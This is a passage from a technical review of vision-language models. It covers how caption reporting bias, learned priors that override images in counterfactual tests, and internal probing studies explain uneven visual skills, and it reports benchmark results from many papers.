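The team could not afford to caption a large training set this way, so it tested the effect on a model indirectly. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that the new instructions had produced. The counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions. The team also trained a control model on the same number of examples, 6.9% of which involved counting.

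The model scored 54.4% on counting after the extra counting practice, compared with 50.7% in the control. The paper gives the score before fine-tuning as 49.8% in one table and 48.9% in another. Only 48.9% is possible with 507 questions, so 49.8% probably has two digits swapped. The gain over the control is 19 questions, which is small enough that chance could account for much of it. The model also practised on counting questions, not on captions that happen to contain numbers. The experiment therefore shows at most that direct practice helps a little, and it doesn't show whether better captions would help.

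### Inside one training mixture

Few developers publish enough to show what their models learn from. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS are an exception with Apertus 1.5, a fully open model described in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). The training pools for its smaller, 8-billion-parameter version contain 821.6 million samples with images.

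Xu and colleagues sorted about 1% of the images in six of their large datasets into 61 types, 26 for graphics and 35 for photographs. Among photographs, objects such as clothing, food, vehicles and household goods were heavily over-represented, followed by people. Insects, astronomy and historic sites made up a small share. Among graphics, brand logos, book covers, scientific plots and pictures with overlaid quotations were common, while data tables, maps and flowcharts were scarce. The researchers suggest that logos are common because companies and advertisers supply much of the web's imagery.

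These figures measure the images themselves, so they concern $v$ in the formula above, not $m$. Flowcharts are scarce in this mixture in the same way that kingbirds are. "Over-represented" means more common than under an equal split between types, but there is no particular reason to want as many pictures of insects as of people.

Another weakness is that CLIP did the sorting, so if it is bad at recognising flowcharts, it will count too few of them. The team inspected examples that CLIP had labelled with high confidence, which can reveal wrong labels but not missed flowcharts.

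The model can pick up reporting bias from captioning, which was the largest training signal in the whole mixture, ahead of classification, locating and counting objects, answering questions and reading documents. Where the original captions were missing or uninformative, the team often had other VLMs write new ones. These captions can describe more of the picture, but they can also contain factual errors, and the models that wrote them learned from human captions.

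To correct the balance, the developers also shifted the mixture towards charts and diagrams late in pretraining, including 4.3 million samples from a dataset called ChartNet. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, the best result among the fully open models in the comparison. It scored 84.9% on CountBench, a counting test, but only 32.5% on MMSI and 43.9% on MindCube, two tests of spatial reasoning. These results are consistent with the idea that a skill depends on training aimed at it, but they do not test it, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the report does not compare versions trained with and without the charts.

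### Results that the account does not explain

Missing information in captions can't be the whole explanation, because some results show models becoming good at things captions rarely state or staying bad at things captions state often.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher on position than the 7-billion version, but it was no better at negation and hardly any better at counting. A larger language model can evidently learn more from the same kind of training text. Molmo did much better than LLaVA-1.5 on position and somewhat better on time, although a smaller share of its training text described position or time. Part of its advantage on position may come from training data with object coordinates, which the keyword search did not count.

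By 2024, several VLMs had almost solved the position test, including Qwen2-VL-7B at 98.3%. Their developers did not publish the full training data, so the gains could come from scale, from examples made to teach position, or from both. Success on this test, which uses two household objects, does not extend to spatial reasoning in general. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tests depth, orientation, navigation and other spatial skills in realistic scenes. On its open-ended questions, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%. People scored 64.9%, so the questions are hard for them too.

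The most direct evidence against the account comes from training models on captions that include the missing spatial information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. The models then had to choose which of two photographs matched a caption about left or right. Their average accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing, and it did not rise with the share of informative captions. Accuracy also showed no detectable change when the captions were false half the time.

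The likely reason is CLIP's matching objective, since the object names are usually enough to pick out the correct caption. In the models trained on captions that all stated a relation, the text vectors for "left" and "right" remained almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. Accuracy was still between 47% and 53% when captions with left and right swapped were added to the same batch so that the objects alone no longer identified the correct one. Kamath and colleagues had found in 2023 that giving more weight to captions with prepositions was not enough.

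Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used a dataset that was tiny by CLIP's standards, and they note that other researchers have achieved small gains with different data and tests. Their result also may not apply to a full VLM. A model that learns to write captions has to predict the word "left", so it cannot ignore the word as CLIP can. That could explain why VLMs learned the position test while CLIP models did not.

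Vision encoders can learn some visual skills without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes encoders trained on images alone. Encoders trained on only the 1.3% of images richest in text, charts and similar material became better at supporting text and chart reading, and could even beat a CLIP model trained with captions on the full dataset. Such skills depend on $v$ rather than $m$, at least while the encoder is learning. The combined model still needs some text to learn to answer questions about what the encoder has picked up.

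## When a learned expectation overrides the image

A VLM can answer many questions about ordinary photographs without using them. If a user asks how many legs a dog has, the model can reply "four" because dogs have four legs, and that will nearly always be correct. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced ordinary pictures with random noise, and eight models still answered about 95% of commonsense questions correctly. The models were relying on a prior, as when a model answers "10:10" for any clock, and this can make recall look like counting or measuring.

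### Pairing an ordinary image with an altered one

To test whether a model uses a picture, researchers make a counterfactual image, a copy altered so that the usual answer is wrong. For example, they might give a dog a fifth leg, then ask how many legs the dog has in each version. If the model answers "four" both times, its correct answer for the original may not have come from counting.

Each answer to an altered image is either correct, the answer that the prior predicts, or some other mistake:

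$$\text{accuracy} + \text{bias rate} + \text{other errors} = 100\%$$

The split helps separate recall from poor counting. A model that counts badly should sometimes answer "six" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, while a model that relies on recall will answer "four" almost every time. Ordinary images don't allow this distinction because the usual answer is also the correct one, so *CounterCount* (2026), a counting test, reports only accuracy for them. Yes/no questions don't allow it either, since a wrong answer is automatically the expected one.

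### Seven categories, from animals to grids

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They made the animal and logo pictures with image generators, drew the rest with code, and had people check every image. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

| Category | Alteration | Ordinary images | Altered images |
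|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 100% | 2.1% |
| Logos | An extra element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 100% | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 100% | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 100% | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 100% | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | The well-known answer made false | 78.0% | 23.7% |
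| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | – | 22.4% |

The scores of 100% come from a small check on unaltered images. Vo and colleagues report an average of 17.05% on altered images, but that includes a score of 50.9% for the illusions, which is an average over both ordinary and altered versions. Counting only the altered illusions lowers the overall average to 13.2%.

The models gave the answer predicted by the prior 75.7% of the time. For animals, 94.1% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. People counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, so difficulty can't explain the errors. Someone who can count four legs can also count five, so the models' perfect score on ordinary animals must have come largely from knowing how many legs animals usually have. A model can count a normal dog's legs correctly from memory alone, even though the task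 seems similar to counting an altered dog's legs.

The differences between the altered categories are harder to interpret because the strength of the prior is only one of several things that vary between them. Accuracy was 17.6% on shoe logos and 0.4% on car logos, but a car's badge takes up much less of the picture than a shoe's stripe does. All five models scored zero on Go boards, but telling 18 or 20 lines from the usual 19 is tedious for people too. On chess pieces, the three models that reason before answering all scored above 26%, and the other two scored below 10%.

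A model can apparently form a prior from the rest of an image, not just from memorised facts. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that the pattern predicted in 43.5% of cases.

### Large differences within one model

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, introduced PriVE-Bench, which covers five other domains and sorts answers into the three groups described above. GPT-5's results were as follows:

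| Domain | Ordinary images, correct | Altered images, correct | Altered images, prior's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects ("industry") | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Presence of an expected part | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Fashion logos and monograms | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Brain scans | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |

The altered brain scans contain a tumour region copied from a different type of scan, and the model has to notice the mismatch.

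On ordinary images, GPT-5 did better on counting than on common objects, so a general difference in difficulty does not explain the 70-point gap between altered common objects and altered counting images. Oddly, it scored higher on altered common objects than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the two sets of questions were not equally easy to answer or score. It scored low even on ordinary brain scans, so much of its weakness there did not come from the alterations.

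The test is also harder than normal use because the prompts include the usual fact before the question, and Sun, Tu and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could.

Gemma-3-12B, another model in the study, scored 66.8% on altered brain scans, more than twice GPT-5's score, but only 31.1% on ordinary ones. It probably tended to report a mismatch whether or not there was one, which would not have been clear from the altered scans alone.

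Earlier work on colour and size also found that models do not always follow the prior. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on images such as a blue strawberry or a fly drawn larger than a strawberry. The models correctly answered 82% to 94% of questions about the objects in the picture. A strawberry's colour fills the whole object, while a fifth leg is a small detail among similar ones. The models may therefore rely on the image when the property is easy to see, and on the prior when they would have to find and count separate parts.

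### Does the answer change when an illusion does?

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A model can answer "equal" by comparing the two circles or by recognising the famous figure. To find out which it is doing, researchers redraw the figure so that the two central circles differ in size.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 27 illusions and 15 models. It also uses control images without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. It asks each question in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and requires both answers to be correct.

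| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 detected the change in about half of the control images but almost never in the illusion figures. Recognising the figure seems to have prevented it from reporting a difference that it could often detect. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also failed on most altered controls, so its errors came more from weak vision or trouble with the paired questions than from a strong prior.

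Sun, Li and colleagues compare the two drops in accuracy:

$$R = \frac{|\text{illusion, original} - \text{illusion, altered}|}{|\text{control, original} - \text{control, altered}|}$$

GPT-5's $R$ is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97. The paper interprets values well above 1 as memory overriding vision, values near 1 as competition between the two, and values below 1 as limited vision. This ratio cannot identify the cause by itself. A model that called every pair equal would score 100% on the equal pairs and 0% on the unequal ones, with or without the illusion, so its $R$ would be 1 even though memory and vision were not competing. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls also fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, which is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see. These problems weaken the explanations for individual models, but GPT-5 still clearly failed to change its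 answer.

In November 2026, Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* tested much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and varied the question. The study collected 460,800 answers about newly drawn versions of 25 illusions. When asked what was physically true, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which line *looked* longer, it gave that answer 87% to 89% of the time, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal.

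Some of these answers depended on the drawing, not only on how well known the figure is. Watanabe reversed the parts that cause each illusion, which should make the other line or circle look larger. With reasoning on, Sonnet switched its choice to match for many figures, including the Ebbinghaus. The models may have a visual bias like people's, or they may have learned how people describe such drawings. Watanabe's data cannot show which.

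For other figures, recognising the figure was enough for the models to report the illusion. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle that people see between three notched discs. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle for people, both models still reported one in at least 90% of cases. They also reported a spiral or movement in nearly all control images for the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. For the rotating snakes, Haiku named the same direction of rotation however the image was drawn.

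Sonnet's excellent results on physical questions do not show that the newer models have overcome the problem seen in GPT-5. Watanabe put real 10% differences only in control images, where Sonnet found nearly all of them. In the illusion figures, the compared lines or circles were always equal, so a model could answer correctly by remembering that they are equal in the famous version. A harder test is to put an unequal pair inside a familiar figure.

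### What reduces the errors

Asking a model to look carefully improves its counting only slightly. Vo and colleagues found that telling five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points.

On illusions involving size, a similar instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 64.0 points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84.3 points. GPT-5 seems to have switched from habitually answering "same" to habitually answering "different". Testing only altered images would have misleadingly shown a large improvement.

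Vo and colleagues got a larger improvement by removing or changing the background, which raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the bias rate from 75.7% to 35.1%. But the share of other errors rose from about 7% to 27%, so many answers changed from the expected number to a different wrong number. This means that weak counting was a second problem, in addition to the learned expectation.

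When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples and a hint that the pictured animal had an unusual number of legs, its bias rate fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

Tools that enlarge part of the image have had mixed results. With access to them, o4-mini gained 1.9 points, partly because it used them on only 30% of the questions. Sun, Tu and colleagues removed that choice by supplying the enlarged view themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from a zoomed panel, and GPT-5 gained 4.5 from a crop. Five of six open models lost accuracy even with the better of the two views. A model must still count the legs or wings in an enlarged view, and the zoomed panel lowered average accuracy on counting questions by 3.1 points.

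Showing the ordinary and altered images together raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points and helped seven of the eight models overall. But it made every model except GPT-5 worse at answering whether an expected part was present.

The largest gains without a loss on ordinary images come from worked examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, and judging direction and relative position. They gave each model up to 32 example images with correct answers. These were the changes with 16 examples:

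| Model | Altered images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |

If the examples had only taught the answer format, both columns should have risen by similar amounts. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already had the visual skills and that the prior was suppressing them. They also blocked the parts of the image representation that identified the animal. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points without any examples, while blocking the same number of other parts helped less.

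The examples may also have weakened the prior. Where possible, half of them showed altered images, which is evidence that oddities are common in this set. The two models' counting accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points, which is consistent with them predicting unusual numbers too often.

Giving models examples did not make up for a missing skill. Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes in an image, a task where no learned expectation applies. Examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others, including 10 and 15.

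These results make it harder to tell whether a model has one general skill or many local ones. A model can have a counting skill that works on unfamiliar animals but not use it on an animal it recognises, because it answers from what it has learned about that animal. In that case, a low score on altered images reflects a failure to apply the skill, and training on more images of five-legged dogs might not be the only remedy. For larger numbers, the counting skill itself is unreliable.

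### Scores of newer models

GPT-5 scored 30.7% on Vo and colleagues' images, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Grok 4 scored 17.7%. Molmo-72B and the very small Moondream-2B, which both had training aimed at counting, averaged 36.0%, so general capability was not the main requirement for scoring well.

Open models from 2026 vary widely on Wang and colleagues' mixed set of ordinary and altered images. Without examples, Gemma-4-31B scored 75.2% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.1%. With 16 examples, they scored 86.6% and 74.5%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 26 points lower than the older Qwen3-VL-32B without examples, so a newer release does not reliably depend less on its priors. Even Gemma-4-31B answered only 40.9% of the animal-counting questions correctly without examples.

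### When following the prior is sensible

A defender of the models could reply that they are right to distrust a picture of a five-legged dog. Such dogs are extremely rare, and an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail, a shadow or part of another animal. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a careful observer should assign:

$$\frac{P(5 \mid \text{image})}{P(4 \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 5)}{P(\text{image} \mid 4)} \times \frac{P(5)}{P(4)}$$

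Suppose that one dog picture in 100,000 shows a dog with five legs, and that a blurred image is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of four, so "four" is the sensible answer. If a sharp image is 10 million times more likely with five legs than with four, the odds become about 100 to 1 in favour of five.

This defence works for images that are unclear to the model, which may include some of the car logos, where the altered detail is tiny. It is less convincing for the animals, because Vo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, and probes of one model's vision encoder suggest that information about the leg was available inside the model.

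A sensible observer would also rely more on the image as the evidence in it became stronger. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength of alteration, which looks more like giving a fixed answer than weighing evidence. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied between 22% and 40%, so the image had at least some influence on its answers.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow the image when the question calls for general knowledge. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed three models a strawberry in the wrong colour and asked what colour *most* strawberries are. Accuracy on such colour questions was 84% to 87% with ordinary images but 38% to 47% with altered ones. These models followed the image, whereas different models ignored it in the leg-counting tests, although in both cases the question made clear which source to use. The comparison does not prove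 that any one model makes both mistakes, but it suggests that reliance on a prior is not a consistent policy of caution.

A learned expectation that is almost always right can still make a model useless for inspection. If 1% of the products on an assembly line lack a part, a model that always outputs the usual number of parts is 99% accurate but detects none of the defects.

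## Where inside the model the failure occurs

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may lack usable information about the fifth leg, or it may have that information and still give the usual number for dogs. Both cases produce the same answer, so researchers examine the vectors inside the model to find the stage where the information is lost or stops affecting the answer.

An image passes through the encoder, then the projector, then the language model, and an answer can go wrong at four points. Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a Laysan albatross and asks where the species breeds.

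1. The encoder may produce almost the same vectors for a Laysan albatross as for a black-footed albatross, so nothing later in the model can tell them apart.
2. The projector may lose the difference when it converts or compresses the vectors.
3. The language model may receive the difference but fail to connect it with the name "Laysan albatross", or a learned expectation may outweigh it.
4. The language model may identify the species but lack the fact about where it breeds.

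### What a linear probe measures

To find out what information a stage contains, researchers run images through the model, save the vectors from that stage and train a simple classifier on them. The model itself does not change. The most common choice is a linear probe, which usually takes the average $\bar v$ of an image's vectors and calculates the probability of each possible answer $k$ from weighted sums:

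$$p(k \mid \bar v) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot \bar v + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot \bar v + b_j}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$. If the probe can then separate four-legged from five-legged animals in new images, the vectors must differ systematically between the two groups.

A probe's high score does not show that the language model uses the visual difference the probe detects. The probe learned a single task from labelled examples, often thousands, and chooses from a short list of answers, whereas the language model has to infer from a question which of many visual details matters. The probe may also have learned a different cue from the one the researchers meant to test.

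Nor does a low score prove that the information is missing, because averaging can remove it. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $c$ for content and a part $p$ for position. For a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the average is

$$\bar v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c_{\text{cat}} + p_{\text{left}}) + (c_{\text{dog}} + p_{\text{right}})\right]$$

Swapping the animals gives the same four terms, so the average is the same. No probe on the averages could tell the two pictures apart, but a language model that receives the separate vectors could. Real encoders mix content and position in more complicated ways, so averaging usually loses less than in this example.

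### Overlapping shapes and matching points

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven tasks with simple shapes, such as counting the crossings of two lines or naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58.1%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. Most models did better when the shapes were further apart, and some came close to 100%.

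Two small open models gave wrong answers even though the necessary information had reached the language model. Linear probes trained on vectors from before and after the projector solved the line-crossing task and a task about overlapping circles with at least 99.47% accuracy. This counts against placing the failure in these models' encoders, although the errors look like blurred vision. The four leading models could not be tested this way because their internal vectors are not public.

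The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) includes four of its tasks. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, an online table of benchmark results, lists April 2026 scores of 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. The Qwen3-VL-8B score is approximate, since Wizwand's *visual logic* page gives 66.8 for the same model. The table covers only small models, so it does not show how well the largest ones now do. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, showed a related weakness in 2026, when it often failed to follow a pointer that stopped short of the scale.

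Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks that require little background knowledge. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second picture has four candidates. To test the encoder alone, the researchers picked the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point, which requires no training. For depth, they trained an extra network on top of the encoder, so part of that gap may come from the training. These are the results with CLIP as the encoder:

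| Task | CLIP alone | VLM with CLIP | Same VLM, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |
| Same point in another view or light | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Which image shows a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 25–33% |
| Same part on a similar object | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
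| Part with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 25% |

On most tasks, the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. It also chose the answer letters in similar proportions in both cases, so its bias toward certain letters seems to have come from the language model.

A better encoder did not reliably make a better VLM. DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, was the best of four encoders on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any of them. When matching points across views, DINOv2 scored 81.9% alone and 17.0% in a VLM.

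Fu and colleagues then repeated the direct readout at later stages. It worked about as well after the projector and through most of the language model. The largest drops came in the final layer. The model therefore still had the information but did not use it to answer.

One weakness of this study is that the developers of these VLMs trained only the projector, which connects a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model. The language models therefore had no practice with images, so it is not surprising that they used them badly. However, the researchers found similar drops in three VLMs whose encoders had been trained together with the rest of the model.

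In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also reduced the preference for certain answer letters. When matching points across views, the original model would have had to change 49% of its answers to choose each letter as often as that letter was correct. This figure was 12% after fine-tuning the language model, 36% after fine-tuning the projector and 50% after fine-tuning the encoder.

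This identifies the most effective part to retrain, which is not necessarily the part that caused the failure. If the projector delivers information in an awkward form, the language model can learn to read that form, or the projector could learn to produce a better one.

### The fifth leg

Vo and colleagues, who created the five-legged animals, used probes to check whether an encoder represents the extra leg. They tested LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small VLM with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They trained the probes on 5,598 pictures to tell four legs from five, then had them classify 696 new ones. They repeated the test with drawings of four or five rectangles, where no learned expectation applies.

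| | Animals, 4 or 5 legs | 4 or 5 rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The probe on the last layer was still correct about 89% of the time, so most of the loss happened when the model turned its internal vectors into an answer.

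The model also miscounted a third of the rectangle drawings, so the learned expectation was not the only problem. A probe could separate the two kinds of drawing perfectly, but the model could not reliably turn that difference into a correct count.

The probe's 95.26% score may partly reflect traces of editing, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by adding a leg to ordinary ones. The rectangles do not have this problem because a program drew them. Telling four from five is also easier than counting without knowing the possible answers. The result also comes from one tiny model, while the low counting scores in the previous section came mostly from much larger ones.

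### Recognition and counting compared with position

The stage at which a model fails may depend on the task. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes at each stage of several older open VLMs. To check that the probes were not simply learning the tasks themselves, they also trained them on shuffled labels. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5:

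| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

The projector lost little information on any of these tasks. For breeds and species, nearly all the loss came after the projector, and a larger language model recovered only part of it. In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

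Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the projector and language model were jointly trained on too few examples of fine distinctions. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples (0.17%) concerned dog breeds. If they are right, the encoder has a fairly general ability to tell similar animals apart, but the model must learn to link appearance to name separately for each breed. A model could then show the pattern that the local-skills hypothesis predicts even though its encoder generalises well.

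Spatial relations are different because the probe was already weak at the encoder. The researchers conclude that the encoder loses the information, but their results show that it keeps more than the probe found. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while the probe on its encoder reached 50.5%. A language model without the images scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so LLaVA-1.5's extra correct answers must have come from information about position in the encoder's vectors. The probe worked on averaged vectors, and averaging may have hidden some of that information.

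A more cautious conclusion is that position is harder to extract from the encoder than object identity or number. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 could extract some positional information because of its training data. They estimate that about 35% of its instruction data involved spatial arrangement, compared with 26% for LLaVA-NeXT, a model of the same size that scored 25 points lower, at 37.6%. That difference in data is small for such a large gap in scores. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found positions in only 4.7% of LLaVA-1.5's training texts, so the 35% estimate probably uses a much broader definition.

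### An artificial task with a known intermediate step

Researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a VLM must compute to answer correctly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task. The networks in the study have about 40,000 parameters and process short sequences of records rather than images, so they are not VLMs.

Each input, called a board, has four records that add amounts to five slots. Only the first slot's total matters. A high total switches a hidden setting on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the probabilities that the next board's total will be low, middling or high, which depend on the setting.

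Tsiokos trained three networks on the predictions alone, then used linear probes to see which intermediate totals they had learned to represent. Training raised the probes' accuracy on the first slot's total from 26–37% of boards to 97–98%. For the other four slots, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks had learned the totals unevenly, according to what the predictions required.

Average error was tiny, but the networks failed on some specially constructed sequences. In a later set of three networks, nearly all misclassified boards had totals within one unit of a cutoff between low, middling and high.

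How well networks used the same information also depended on its form. Three networks misclassified 317, 121 and 10 of 24,435 boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals as numbers, but 0, 0 and 2 when each possible total had its own input. A VLM's projector could similarly pass on a detail in a form that the language model uses poorly, although this experiment cannot show that it does.

Uneven learning of the totals explains only some of the failures. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences with large errors and found that 20 involved a misread board and three involved a failure to carry the setting forward. The other 19 remained unexplained. Some networks failed the study's reliability tests even with exact totals.

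### Common and specialised subjects

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on fine distinctions, such as those between similar species. Accuracy fell as the categories became narrower. InternVL3, an open VLM, got 99.8% of multiple-choice questions right when it only had to tell birds from other classes such as insects. It got 90.8% right when asked for a bird's genus and 61.2% when asked for the species.

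To find out where such errors arise, the researchers compared answers with linear probes on the encoder in two common and two specialised collections. Qwen3-VL had the following results:

| Collection | Multiple choice | True or false | Encoder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in ordinary photographs | 92.3% | 81.4% | 55.7% |
| Dog breeds | 96.3% | 92.5% | 77.3% |
| Skin conditions | 66.5% | 67.7% | 72.5% |
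| Aircraft seen from above | 71.3% | 62.9% | 96.0% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is an important limit in the common collections, while the main problem in the specialised ones is connecting what the encoder captures with the right concept. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. For aircraft seen from above, the probe picked the correct type out of all the types 96.0% of the time, but the model often failed to pick it from a limited list or to confirm a single name. The encoder had clearly separated the types, so the failure came later. Further training on specialised images improved the answers substantially, which suggests that the model lacked practice connecting these images with names.

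For ordinary photographs of aircraft, the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because a low probe score next to a high multiple-choice score may only reflect the probe's harder task of choosing among every type in the collection. A comparison with a specialised recognition system is better evidence. That system identified 95.4% of these aircraft, while a linear classifier using a VLM's vectors identified 78.9%. The photographs therefore contain useful detail that the encoder does not represent in an easily readable form.

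Neither explanation fully fits the skin results. In Qwen3-VL, the probe scored only 6 points higher than the multiple-choice answers. In the older LLaVA, the gap was 39 points (81.3% compared with 41.8%). The main weakness may therefore depend on the model, even when the images are the same.

### Failing to recognise and failing to know

Some questions also require a fact that is not in the picture. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of tests to sort errors on such questions. They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, then asked the same about three wrong names. A model passed only if it said yes to the correct name and no to the three wrong ones, which random answers would do once in 16 attempts on average.

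If the model passed but had answered the original question incorrectly, the researchers asked it again with the name included. "What year was this actor born?" became "What year was Tom Cruise born?" A correct answer meant the model knew the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. If the model was wrong again, the researchers counted the fact as unknown to it.

The study covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image, which left a harder set than usual. The ranges show the differences between models:

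| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Knew the fact only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Did not know the fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Missing facts were usually the largest group, and their true share may be higher because the procedure stops at the first failure. If a model fails to recognise a moth, the procedure does not check whether it also lacks the fact about the moth. The middle group may contain undetected recognition errors, because a model can reject three randomly chosen animals without being able to name the species in the picture. The name in the second question then gives the model new information.

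The team also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model answered. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the subject, added the model's own identification to the question, or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain must have come from GPT-5's knowledge, so it does not measure how accurate the predictions were. The probes were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but failed to retrieve.

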